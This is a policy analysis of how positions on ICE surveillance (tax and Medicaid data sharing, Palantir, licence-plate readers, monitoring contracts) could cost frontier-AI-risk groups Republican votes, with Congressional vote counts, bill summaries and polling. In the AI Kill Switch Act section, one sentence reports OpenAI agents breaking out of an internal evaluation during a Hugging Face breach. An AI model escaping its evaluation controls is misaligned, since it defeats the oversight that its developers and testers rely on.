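# What positions on immigration surveillance cost groups seeking bipartisan frontier AI laws

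## ICE surveillance and the choice it poses for AI safety groups

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests and deports people. Much of its work is finding them by matching a name to a current address, car, phone or face. ICE gets that information from other public bodies' records, from companies that sell data and software, and from what its own agents collect in the street.

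Congress has funded a rapid expansion of this work. ICE's budget rose from $9.8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $85.1 billion in fiscal 2025, the year of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a Republican tax and spending law, according to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, a critical brief from the University of Michigan (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026).

Some of the tools ICE buys are AI systems, so ICE surveillance now concerns organisations with little history in immigration politics. These include frontier-risk groups, which campaign mainly for laws against catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. They want votes from both parties, and they have to decide whether to say anything about ICE.

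### Records from other agencies

In ICE data sharing, other public bodies provide ICE with records they hold for other purposes. The main court fights have been over tax and health records.

In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of some 1.28 million people it suspected of being in the country unlawfully, and the IRS began processing the list in July. The law requires ICE to give the IRS an address for each taxpayer it asks about, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real ZIP code, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, a Reuters report. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) recounts from the court's decision that some requests carried entries such as "unknown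 address" and that ICE listed the same person as the contact for every case. The IRS handed over 47,289 records, about 3.7% of those requested, before a judge stopped the procedure.

Health records come from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the states run with the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Federal policy used to be not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Judge Vince Chhabria, who is hearing the states' challenge in California, called the change an "abrupt departure" in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Gibbons-Shapiro also lists driver's licence, voter registration and Social Security data among the records DHS has sought or searched in bulk.

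### From a hospital visit to an arrest lead

This hypothetical example follows a man without legal status who receives emergency treatment at a hospital. The systems involved are real, but public evidence is stronger for some steps than for others in the path that could lead ICE from the hospital to his home.

1. *The state records him.* Emergency Medicaid can pay for such care regardless of immigration status. His state now holds his address and date of birth, and it sends its enrolment data to CMS. This is routine.
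2. *CMS sends a file to ICE.* Court filings document this step. On 7 January 2026 CMS transferred a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, as described in NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).
3. *ICE passes the file to Palantir*, a data analytics company. The filings document this too, for the same dataset. Federal officials told the states that the data had travelled over a Microsoft Teams chat.
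4. *His address appears in ELITE*, a Palantir app that shows agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. Gibbons-Shapiro describes a "confidence score" in the app, based on how recent and accurate the information is likely to be. The app's function is on record. That this man's address reached it from a Medicaid file is inferred, although Fortune (2026) relayed reports in January that agents were using Medicaid data to track deportation targets.
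5. *A contractor checks the address.* ICE has hired 13 companies for "skip tracing", the trade of locating people who have moved, and each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. Whether addresses from Medicaid go to these companies is inferred.
6. *Agents treat the address as an arrest lead.* This is inferred, and the government's statements point partly the other way. CMS sent ICE the January dataset a second time by mistake, and an ICE section chief declared in court that staff deleted that file and did not use it for law enforcement. He also disclosed that a wider search a day later found half a dozen users who still had copies of the January dataset. Palantir says that the dataset has been purged.

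The process is shorter with tax records because ICE starts with a name and asks the IRS for an address, so the person is already a target when ICE makes the request. Any account of what ICE did with the 47,289 records it received is also an inference.

### Tools and contracts

Under an enforcement surveillance contract, a company supplies ICE or DHS with tools or data to find, identify or monitor people. In September 2026 ICE awarded one worth $125 million to Thomson Reuters Special Services. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* that it will let the agency monitor a million people continuously, with the stated aim of spotting likely crime and fraud before they happen. In an earlier request to industry, ICE listed court and property records, social media posts, geolocation and international travel among the data it wanted.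 More than 50 companies responded, but after ICE changed the requirements, it received a single offer.

The contract's predecessor was a similar monitoring service that the defence company CACI ran for ICE from September 2020 to March 2025, with about $106 million obligated. It began in Donald Trump's first term and continued through all of Joe Biden's. The volume of data and ICE's use of it have grown since, but a group that objects to continuous monitoring as such is objecting to something that administrations of both parties bought.

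ERO ONE is a planned programme with no staff yet. Procurement documents that ICE posted in September describe contractors who would work as intelligence analysts for its deportation branch, looking for "trends, patterns, relationships, threats, and intelligence gaps". *$100 Million ICE "Intelligence" Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the number of analysts as 142 in one place and 172 in another. Stanley predicts that they will use AI to draw inferences about people and their contacts, and the documents do list analysis of networks and relationships as part of the work.

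Besides its part in ELITE, Palantir builds ImmigrationOS, the platform that combines government records with commercial data and helps ICE rank its targets. According to Gibbons-Shapiro, Palantir's dashboards on individuals have received more than $113 million in federal money. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that its staff only help to integrate and analyse it.

Flock Safety has sold nearly 80,000 automated licence plate readers to police departments, shops, schools and churches. Local police have searched Flock's database for immigration purposes, including in states that forbid them to help with immigration enforcement. The Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency, access to the state's camera data, and he ordered the company to stop. Gibbons-Shapiro also writes that ICE has recently contracted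 with Flock directly. The Illinois finding does not establish this, and a group that wants to criticise Flock has stronger evidence about access through local police.

Mobile Fortify is a DHS phone app that lets agents photograph a face or take a fingerprint and compare it with government databases. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that agents have sometimes trusted its results over a birth certificate, and that the software is less accurate for people with darker skin.

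Nobody outside the government has a full list of such systems. Mackler writes that lawsuit records show ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when DHS's public inventory listed only 23. ICE also plans to monitor social media around the clock, with nearly 30 contractors and a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. She points out that 30 people cannot meaningfully review that output.

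### What the courts allow

For now, the IRS may not use its bulk procedure for sharing taxpayer data with ICE. Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, unanimously upheld a district judge's November 2025 decision on 8 September 2026. The judges held that the procedure probably violates section 6103 of the tax code, which keeps tax returns confidential. They called the administration's argument that the block hampered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The IRS can still answer individual requests that meet the statute's conditions for criminal investigations. A second appeals court, in Boston, heard a related case on 7 October, and its judges suggested that the administration's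 reading of the criminal exception could expose nearly anyone's returns, according to Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Sharing Medicaid data with ICE is partly lawful. In December 2025, Judge Chhabria let CMS give ICE the citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID of people in the suing states who lack legal status (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*, 2025). The order took effect on 6 January 2026, and the next day ICE received a dataset that went beyond it. After officials admitted this in late May, Chhabria paused the transfers for immigration enforcement. On 3 September he ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). Within a week he had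 told 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction, because he was unsure how it should apply to people the government shields from deportation on the grounds that they arrived as children (Lotshaw, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, 2026). It is unclear whether the May pause still holds.

The administration has also won in court. In September, a federal judge in New York refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). Under current rulings, a frontier-risk group would be wrong to call all ICE data sharing illegal.

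### The government's case and the objections

The case for the tools starts with ICE's legal duty, because Congress has made some people deportable, immigration judges have ordered many of them removed, and officers need to know where they live. The government already holds many of the addresses. After the IRS ruling, DHS said it would keep using "all available legal tools" to find people with final removal orders, and Chhabria accepted in the December order that ICE is allowed to have basic contact details. ICE also justifies the monitoring contract as a way to prevent crime and fraud. There is little other public justification, since DHS declined to tell Wilkinson what safeguards it applies, citing "law enforcement sensitive methods".

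The objection about accuracy has the firmest evidence, because officials have conceded part of it in court. One Medicaid dataset that was supposed to cover refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives a likely reason in *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*. If CMS holds the same data that researchers can see, nobody can tell from it who lacks legal status.

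A similar problem arose this autumn when officers of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, visited the homes of people whom a data match had marked as noncitizens who voted. On 21 October Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a Biden appointee, found the data "flawed". Her order bars such visits in nine states until after election night if officers suspect the person is a citizen or rely only on the match. KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026) reports the government's response that staff review the records by hand, that errors are unlikely, and that the needs of law enforcement and election integrity outweigh the remaining risk.

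Critics also doubt that prediction works. Patrick Eddington, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Wilkinson that research gives little support to the idea that anyone can consistently predict who will become a criminal. KFF expects the data sharing to deter immigrant families from seeking health care, which is a reasonable forecast but not an observed effect.

More broadly, Mackler worries that systems built for noncitizens will spread to everyone, as surveillance powers did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She argues mostly by analogy, but the events in Minnesota last winter supplied more direct evidence.

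### Minneapolis

During a surge of immigration enforcement in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26, federal agents shot and killed two civilians, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Human Rights Watch documented surveillance of observers and protesters in Minnesota in December and January, including cases in which agents drove to observers' homes. It is not established how the agents got the addresses. Journalists also reported that agents appeared to scan residents' faces with Mobile Fortify.

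Until then, a technology company could describe its work for ICE as helping to find people with removal orders. Now critics could point to tools being used around people who were only watching. Gibbons-Shapiro writes that ICE has also used Paragon's phone-hacking software and Penlink's location and social media tools on protesters. In the same months, Anthropic and the administration began to argue publicly over limits on how the government may use Anthropic's Claude models.

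More than a dozen states pursued laws requiring federal agents to identify themselves. An appeals court struck down California's on 14 October, ruling that a state cannot directly regulate federal operations without permission from Congress. The outrage has dimmed somewhat since the winter but remains a potent election issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's 'No Vigilantes Act' requiring ID from immigration agents blocked* (2026).

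### Frontier-risk groups and their choice

The main US groups focused on frontier AI risk include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. They differ in tone and in how much they work on other issues. Encode began as a student organisation and also campaigns on more immediate harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, works mainly in Washington. ControlAI and PauseAI US go further than most, wanting governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

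Most AI safety groups ask legislators for a frontier AI bill, which would impose duties such as safety plans, audits or incident reports on developers of the most capable AI models. Many also oppose preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, unless Congress replaces the state duties with comparable ones.

A bill of this kind would affect almost nothing described above. It would not govern licence plate cameras or Medicaid files, and Mackler herself notes that the government "has not needed frontier AI" to build these systems. She proposes disclosure, meaningful human review and independent audits of government agencies. Two of the three resemble what frontier-risk groups want from AI developers, which gives a group a principled reason to speak. But a statement on ICE would not change the text of a frontier AI bill, and would affect the bill only by changing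 what people think of the group.

That effect could arise in two ways. First, legislators and voters often judge a proposal by who supports it, a shortcut political scientists call a source cue. A Republican who learns that a bill's sponsors also campaign against ICE may see the bill as a progressive project. The second way is issue bundling, which means presenting two policies together so that opinion of one affects opinion of the other. A group does this when it puts audits of AI developers and limits on ICE in the same letter or scorecard.

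A group can lose Republican support for a frontier AI bill because of what it says on another subject, such as immigration surveillance. The only Republicans it can lose this way are those still undecided on the bill, since the others would vote the same way whatever the group said. If the group takes no position on immigration surveillance, it can lose progressive support. Civil-liberties organisations such as the ACLU see ICE's databases as a harm that AI and data are doing now, and some of them may see little reason to lend staff, members or political credit to a partner that will not say so.

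A group that condemns the Thomson Reuters contract may therefore lose a Republican co-sponsor it spent a year trying to win over. If it stays silent, it may lose the support of progressive allies when the bill comes up for a vote.

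## Count the Republican votes a frontier AI bill needs

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. From January 2027, they will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska settled the last Senate race and gave Democrats the ninth seat they took from Republicans, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*.

The House count is nearly final. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats had at least 259 seats and Republicans 173, leaving three of the 435 unaccounted for. Two weeks earlier, NPR reported in *These are the races in the House that haven't been called yet* (2026) that a few of the uncalled races were in California, between two candidates of the same party.

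### Votes needed to pass a bill or override a veto

A frontier AI bill needs four Republican votes in the Senate if all 56 Democrats support it. A simple majority can pass a bill there, but opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. In the House, a bill passes with 218 votes if every member votes, so Democrats could lose 41 of their own and still pass it without Republican help.

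The bill then goes to President Trump, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 31 House Republicans, depending on which party holds the last three seats.

| Outcome | Republican senators needed | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
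| Bill passes, Trump signs; all Democrats vote yes | 4 | 0 |
| Congress overrides a veto; all Democrats vote yes | 11 | 28–31 |
| Bill passes, Trump signs; 5 Democratic senators and 20 Democratic representatives vote no | 9 | 0 |
| Congress overrides a veto; 5 Democratic senators and 20 Democratic representatives vote no | 16 | 48–51 |

The numbers of Democratic defectors in the table are invented, but some defections are likely. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but are divided over licensing, liability and taxation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of that bill's supporters may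 find a bill about safety plans and audits too weak to vote for. For each Democratic senator who defects, a group needs one more Republican vote.

Overriding a Trump veto would take seven more Republican senators and about 30 more representatives than passing a bill he signs. In an interview published the day before the election, he said "I'll become Mr. Veto", then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). His administration has so far opposed binding AI safety rules. It is probably best to plan on four Republican senators for a bill he tolerates and 11 for a bill he fights, all of whom would have to defy him openly.

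### How a must-pass bill changes the count

Every year, Congress has to pass 12 appropriations bills, which fund federal agencies, to keep the government running. By long custom, it also passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. Legislators often attach other measures to these bills.

If Congress attached a frontier AI bill to a defence bill, senators would vote on the whole package. A Republican who would never vote for AI audits alone might accept them as part of that package, and Trump could stop them only by vetoing the defence bill too. The package would still need 60 Senate votes, but the most important Republicans would be the few who negotiate its text, mainly party leaders and senior committee members. A group seeking the AI bill would need those negotiators not to object, but might not need any Republican to vote for AI regulation by itself.

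In November, members of both parties in Congress circulated text for the NDAA that would tighten limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues write that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding restrictions. Johnson does not support duties on AI developers, however. In September he said that the companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on development would make the US lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

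The choice of bill also affects how easily a group can keep its AI work separate from immigration. One of the 12 appropriations bills funds DHS, and therefore ICE. If leaders merged that bill with the others, they would negotiate AI duties and ICE's budget together, and Republicans would have more reason to ask where the AI bill's supporters stood on ICE. The NDAA carries less of this risk.

### The bills and their Republican sponsors

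All the bills below lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They still show which duties some Republicans have been willing to support.

**The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)** is the broadest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, lists the main duties:

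- Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan covering catastrophic-risk thresholds, cybersecurity, incident response and decisions about deployment.
- They would have to report safety incidents to the government.
- The very largest would also have to hire licensed independent auditors.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The bill began with three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democrats, and by mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties.

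Its authors now disagree about preemption. As introduced, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Roll Call reports that the bar would last three years, but Broadband Breakfast attributes that limit to an earlier draft from June. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard, but she has not released the full text. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

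The dispute matters to the vote count because preemption was part of what Republicans got in return for the duties. Obernolte and Franklin presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan may therefore lose Republicans if she drops the original clause, but she may lose Democrats if she keeps it, since Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject a bill that caps what states can do. Those losses would have nothing to do with ICE, but a group that criticised ICE in the same month could easily think its criticism had caused them.

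**The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917)** comes from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents broke out of an internal evaluation.

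This bill touches immigration politics more directly than the others because DHS is ICE's parent department. A group that supported it while campaigning against ICE's use of data would be asking Congress to give new powers to a department it accuses of misusing its existing powers. Trahan's bill avoids the problem by giving the job to the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", as she put it in September.

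**The Hawley–Blumenthal bill** would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control. Josh Hawley of Missouri, its Republican sponsor, told Roll Call that the administration already does some of this informally and that he wants to "put a little more process around it". This modest description lets Republican colleagues support the bill without criticising Trump. Hawley also has a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

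Other Republicans have backed narrower measures. Mike Lawler of New York joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in November on the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, this goes beyond Trump's June executive order, which set up voluntary access and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana wants a kill switch controlled by companies rather than by the government. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything more was impossible before the midterms and probably until January.

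### Republicans whose votes are still open

The best recent guide to House Republicans is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which launched on 19 November, after the election. Moran chairs it with two Democrats. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans: Ben Cline, Mike Flood, Pat Harrigan, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy, Blake Moore and Obernolte. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called that number notable, given how firmly the White House opposes regulating AI. Joining doesn't commit members to supporting any bill, although the caucus plans to endorse some.

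In September, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania signed a letter with Obernolte and Franklin urging House leaders to act on AI, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). He may not be in the House in January, because NPR reports that Democrats ousted four Republican incumbents in Pennsylvania's swing districts. A group should check every name from the summer against the election results.

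Franklin, Houchin, Lawler and Fitzpatrick, together with the eight caucus members, make 12 House Republicans identified from these acts. The FRONTIER Act's later cosponsors may add a few. Even if all 12 return in January and vote together, they are fewer than half of the Republicans needed to override a veto.

In the Senate, where only four are needed to end a filibuster, six names stand out. None of the six faced voters this year.

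| Republican | Public act | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Obernolte | Wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan | Would he accept a bill that lets stricter state laws survive? |
| Reps. Franklin and Houchin | Original cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Would they stay if Obernolte left? |
| Rep. Moran | Kill Switch Act; co-chairs the caucus | Does he want audits and published safety plans? |
| Rep. Lawler | American AI Security Act | Does he want duties beyond security reviews? |
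| Reps. Cline, Flood, Harrigan, Mike Kennedy, Maloy and Moore | Founding members of the caucus | Which bill, if any, would they support? |
| Sen. Hawley | Bills on testing and liability | Would he vote for a Commerce Department regime? |
| Sen. John Kennedy | Bill for a company-controlled kill switch | Would he let the government give orders? |
| Sens. John Thune and Ted Cruz | Working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar | The text was unpublished in September |
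| Sens. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson | Broke with their party over state AI laws in 2025 | Do they want any federal duties on developers? |

Only Hawley and Kennedy have introduced their own AI safety bills, so a group would need at least two more senators from among Republicans whose positions are less clear. With so few available, losing one could keep a bill from passing. Thune has the most influence because he leads the Senate Republicans, but his views on the details are the hardest to determine.

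### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, and campaigners often cite that vote as proof that Republicans support AI regulation.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts how it happened. Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, so they could have passed the moratorium without Democrats. Hawley, Paul and Johnson rebelled. Cruz, who wanted the moratorium, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal fell apart after Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. At about one in the morning, it was clear that the moratorium didn't have the votes to pass. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria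 Cantwell in an amendment to remove the clause, and nearly every senator voted for the amendment.

Most of the 99 senators were therefore accepting a defeat that a few Republicans had already caused. Those few are better prospects for supporting a frontier AI bill, but even they were voting to leave states alone, which a senator can do while opposing every federal rule on AI. The vote also shows that a measure attached to a must-pass bill can still fail.

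### The reasons Republicans give

These Republicans give different reasons. Obernolte cites catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership. Franklin likes that the FRONTIER Act covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. Moran argues that Congress does not have to choose between innovation and safety.

In the fight over the moratorium, Republicans spoke more about states' powers and children. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Some evangelicals also object to building something that might supersede human beings, whom they believe God made in his image.

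In a May 2026 letter to Trump, Steve Bannon and 60 others, including about three dozen church leaders, called for an executive order requiring the government to test and approve frontier models before release. Most Republican legislators ask for less. The letter came from Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and its appeal to America First. The letter adds no votes in Congress, but it makes it somewhat harder to accuse a Republican who supports mandatory testing of siding with the left.

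None of these reasons depends on immigration, so a group's view of ICE would not refute any of them. If a position on ICE lost a group votes, it would be through source cues or issue bundling. The Humans First supporters may be especially sensitive to this because they come from the populist wing of Trump's coalition, which Woolf describes as fiercely opposed even to well-paid foreign workers in Silicon Valley. They could plausibly drop a partner that campaigned against deportation tools, but the letter contains no evidence on this.

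### Utah's HB 286 as a baseline

The White House can oppose a Republican's AI bill even when no progressives are involved. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. It applied to developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for widely used chatbots, and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

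Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and considered the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since said he withdrew it.

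Nothing indicates that immigration played a part. The bill did not deal with it, and neither the quoted parts of the letter nor the reporting on the bill's defeat mentions it. Press accounts give the letter's verdict but not its reasons, so immigration can't be ruled out, but the administration's wider policy is enough to explain the letter. Two months earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By July the Federal Trade Commission was seeking comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

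To estimate how much Republican support it would lose by taking a position on ICE, a frontier-risk group first has to set aside the Republicans who would vote no anyway because Trump opposes regulation, because they fear losing to China or because they want stronger preemption. For example, the White House helped kill HB 286 in February without any provocation over ICE. If a group backing the bill had condemned ICE in January, it might well have blamed its own statement for the defeat.

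HB 286 shows that the administration will oppose a state AI bill even when immigration is not involved, but a position on ICE could still lose the votes of legislators who would otherwise resist that pressure. Some Republicans are willing to resist it, including Fiefia, whose public fight with the White House did not stop him from beating a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

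### What changes in Republican-led states

State bills do not face the president's veto, and most state legislatures can pass a law by simple majority. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. In a state where Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, a united party can pass a frontier AI bill without Republican votes, so a group can criticise ICE without losing Republican votes the bill needs.

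In a Republican-led state, by contrast, a group needs most of its votes to come from Republicans, and their leaders can stop a bill before it reaches the floor. The White House wrote to Utah's majority leader, who had that kind of influence. Offending one such leader can therefore do more damage than losing one vote in the US Senate, where a group can look for a replacement among more than 40 Republicans.

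State Republicans also have their own reason to favour state AI laws, because preemption would take power away from them. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against a three-year federal freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told the panel he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

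Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would block the core of Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, while Trahan's version would let HB 286 stand if it protected people better than the federal rules. Fiefia doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year, and he plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. He will then be in the Utah Senate, where Republicans hold a large majority and Democratic votes cannot make up for the Republican votes he loses.

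## Find where Republicans stand on each surveillance practice

A group that opposes ICE surveillance might object to ICE's use of tax records, to databases of protesters, or to any funding for ICE. Most Republican voters share some of these objections, but almost all reject others, so a group needs to identify its objection before it can estimate how much Republican support it would lose.

One way to compare the positions is by partisan distance, which is the percentage-point gap between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans who give a pollster the answer critical of surveillance. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans oppose a practice, the distance is 30 points. The Republican percentage matters too, because two positions can have the same partisan distance even if most Republicans support one and almost none support the other.

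### Tax and health records

Republicans support ICE's access to tax records by a wide margin. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) asked 1,095 adult citizens between 28 March and 1 April 2025 whether they would support letting immigration officials use "IRS tax data to identify immigrants suspected of being in the country illegally". Republicans supported this by 82% to 8%, and Democrats opposed it by 64% to 23%.

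RMG Research polled 1,000 registered voters two weeks later and found similar results among Republicans. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Say Yes To IRS-DHS Deal* (2025) reports that Republicans thought it appropriate for the IRS to give other government agencies information about illegal immigrants, by 79% to 12%. Democrats thought it inappropriate, but only by 52% to 37%. Some Democrats may have objected less because the question mentioned "other government agencies" rather than immigration officials.

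Both polls predate the IRS's transfer of records to ICE, the court rulings against it and the killings in Minneapolis. Republican opinion of ICE has worsened slightly since then. PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), a survey of 5,479 adults from 10 to 18 February, found that 73% of Republicans viewed ICE officers favourably, down from 78% the previous September. A shift of that size would not eliminate the Republican majority for using tax records. Neither of the 2025 polls tested the narrower objection that the IRS broke the law, which has since succeeded in court and might appeal to more Republicans.

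The closest measure for health records comes from KFF (2026), which surveyed 1,343 adults from 24 February to 2 March. It asked how concerned they were about health officials, hospitals or providers "sharing patients' immigration status with ICE or CBP" (CBP is US Customs and Border Protection). Among Republicans, 24% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 86% of Democrats. The question was not about the Medicaid files that the federal government sent to ICE, and people can be concerned about a practice without wanting to ban it.

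KFF also found a large divide among Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Of those who support Trump's MAGA movement, 71% would allow immigration arrests in or around health facilities. Of those who don't, 32% would allow them and 41% would not. Non-MAGA Republicans were at least twice as likely as MAGA Republicans to be concerned about sharing patients' status. A Republican legislator whose voters are mostly outside the movement may therefore have more room to tolerate a critic of ICE than the party average suggests, although the survey's smaller groups have wide margins of error.

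### Purchases from data brokers

Republicans in these polls support limits on government purchases from data brokers more than any other surveillance limit. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal information, such as a phone's location history.

Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling firm, surveyed 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March. Congress was then considering whether to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows some surveillance without a warrant. The pollster told respondents that some members of Congress wanted to stop the government from buying data on "U.S. residents" from brokers without a court order, then gave them three choices.

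| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress should reauthorize FISA as is" | 9% | 17% |
| "Congress should only reauthorize FISA with restrictions on purchasing personal data" | 34% | 41% |
| "Congress should not reauthorize FISA" | 46% | 26% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the restrictions, mainly because so many Democrats wanted the law to lapse. If choosing either restrictions or a lapse counts as criticism of the current law, 80% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans were critical.

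But the question did not mention ICE or immigration. A Republican who objects to intelligence agencies buying a neighbour's location history might still want ICE to buy the address of someone a judge has ordered to leave the country.

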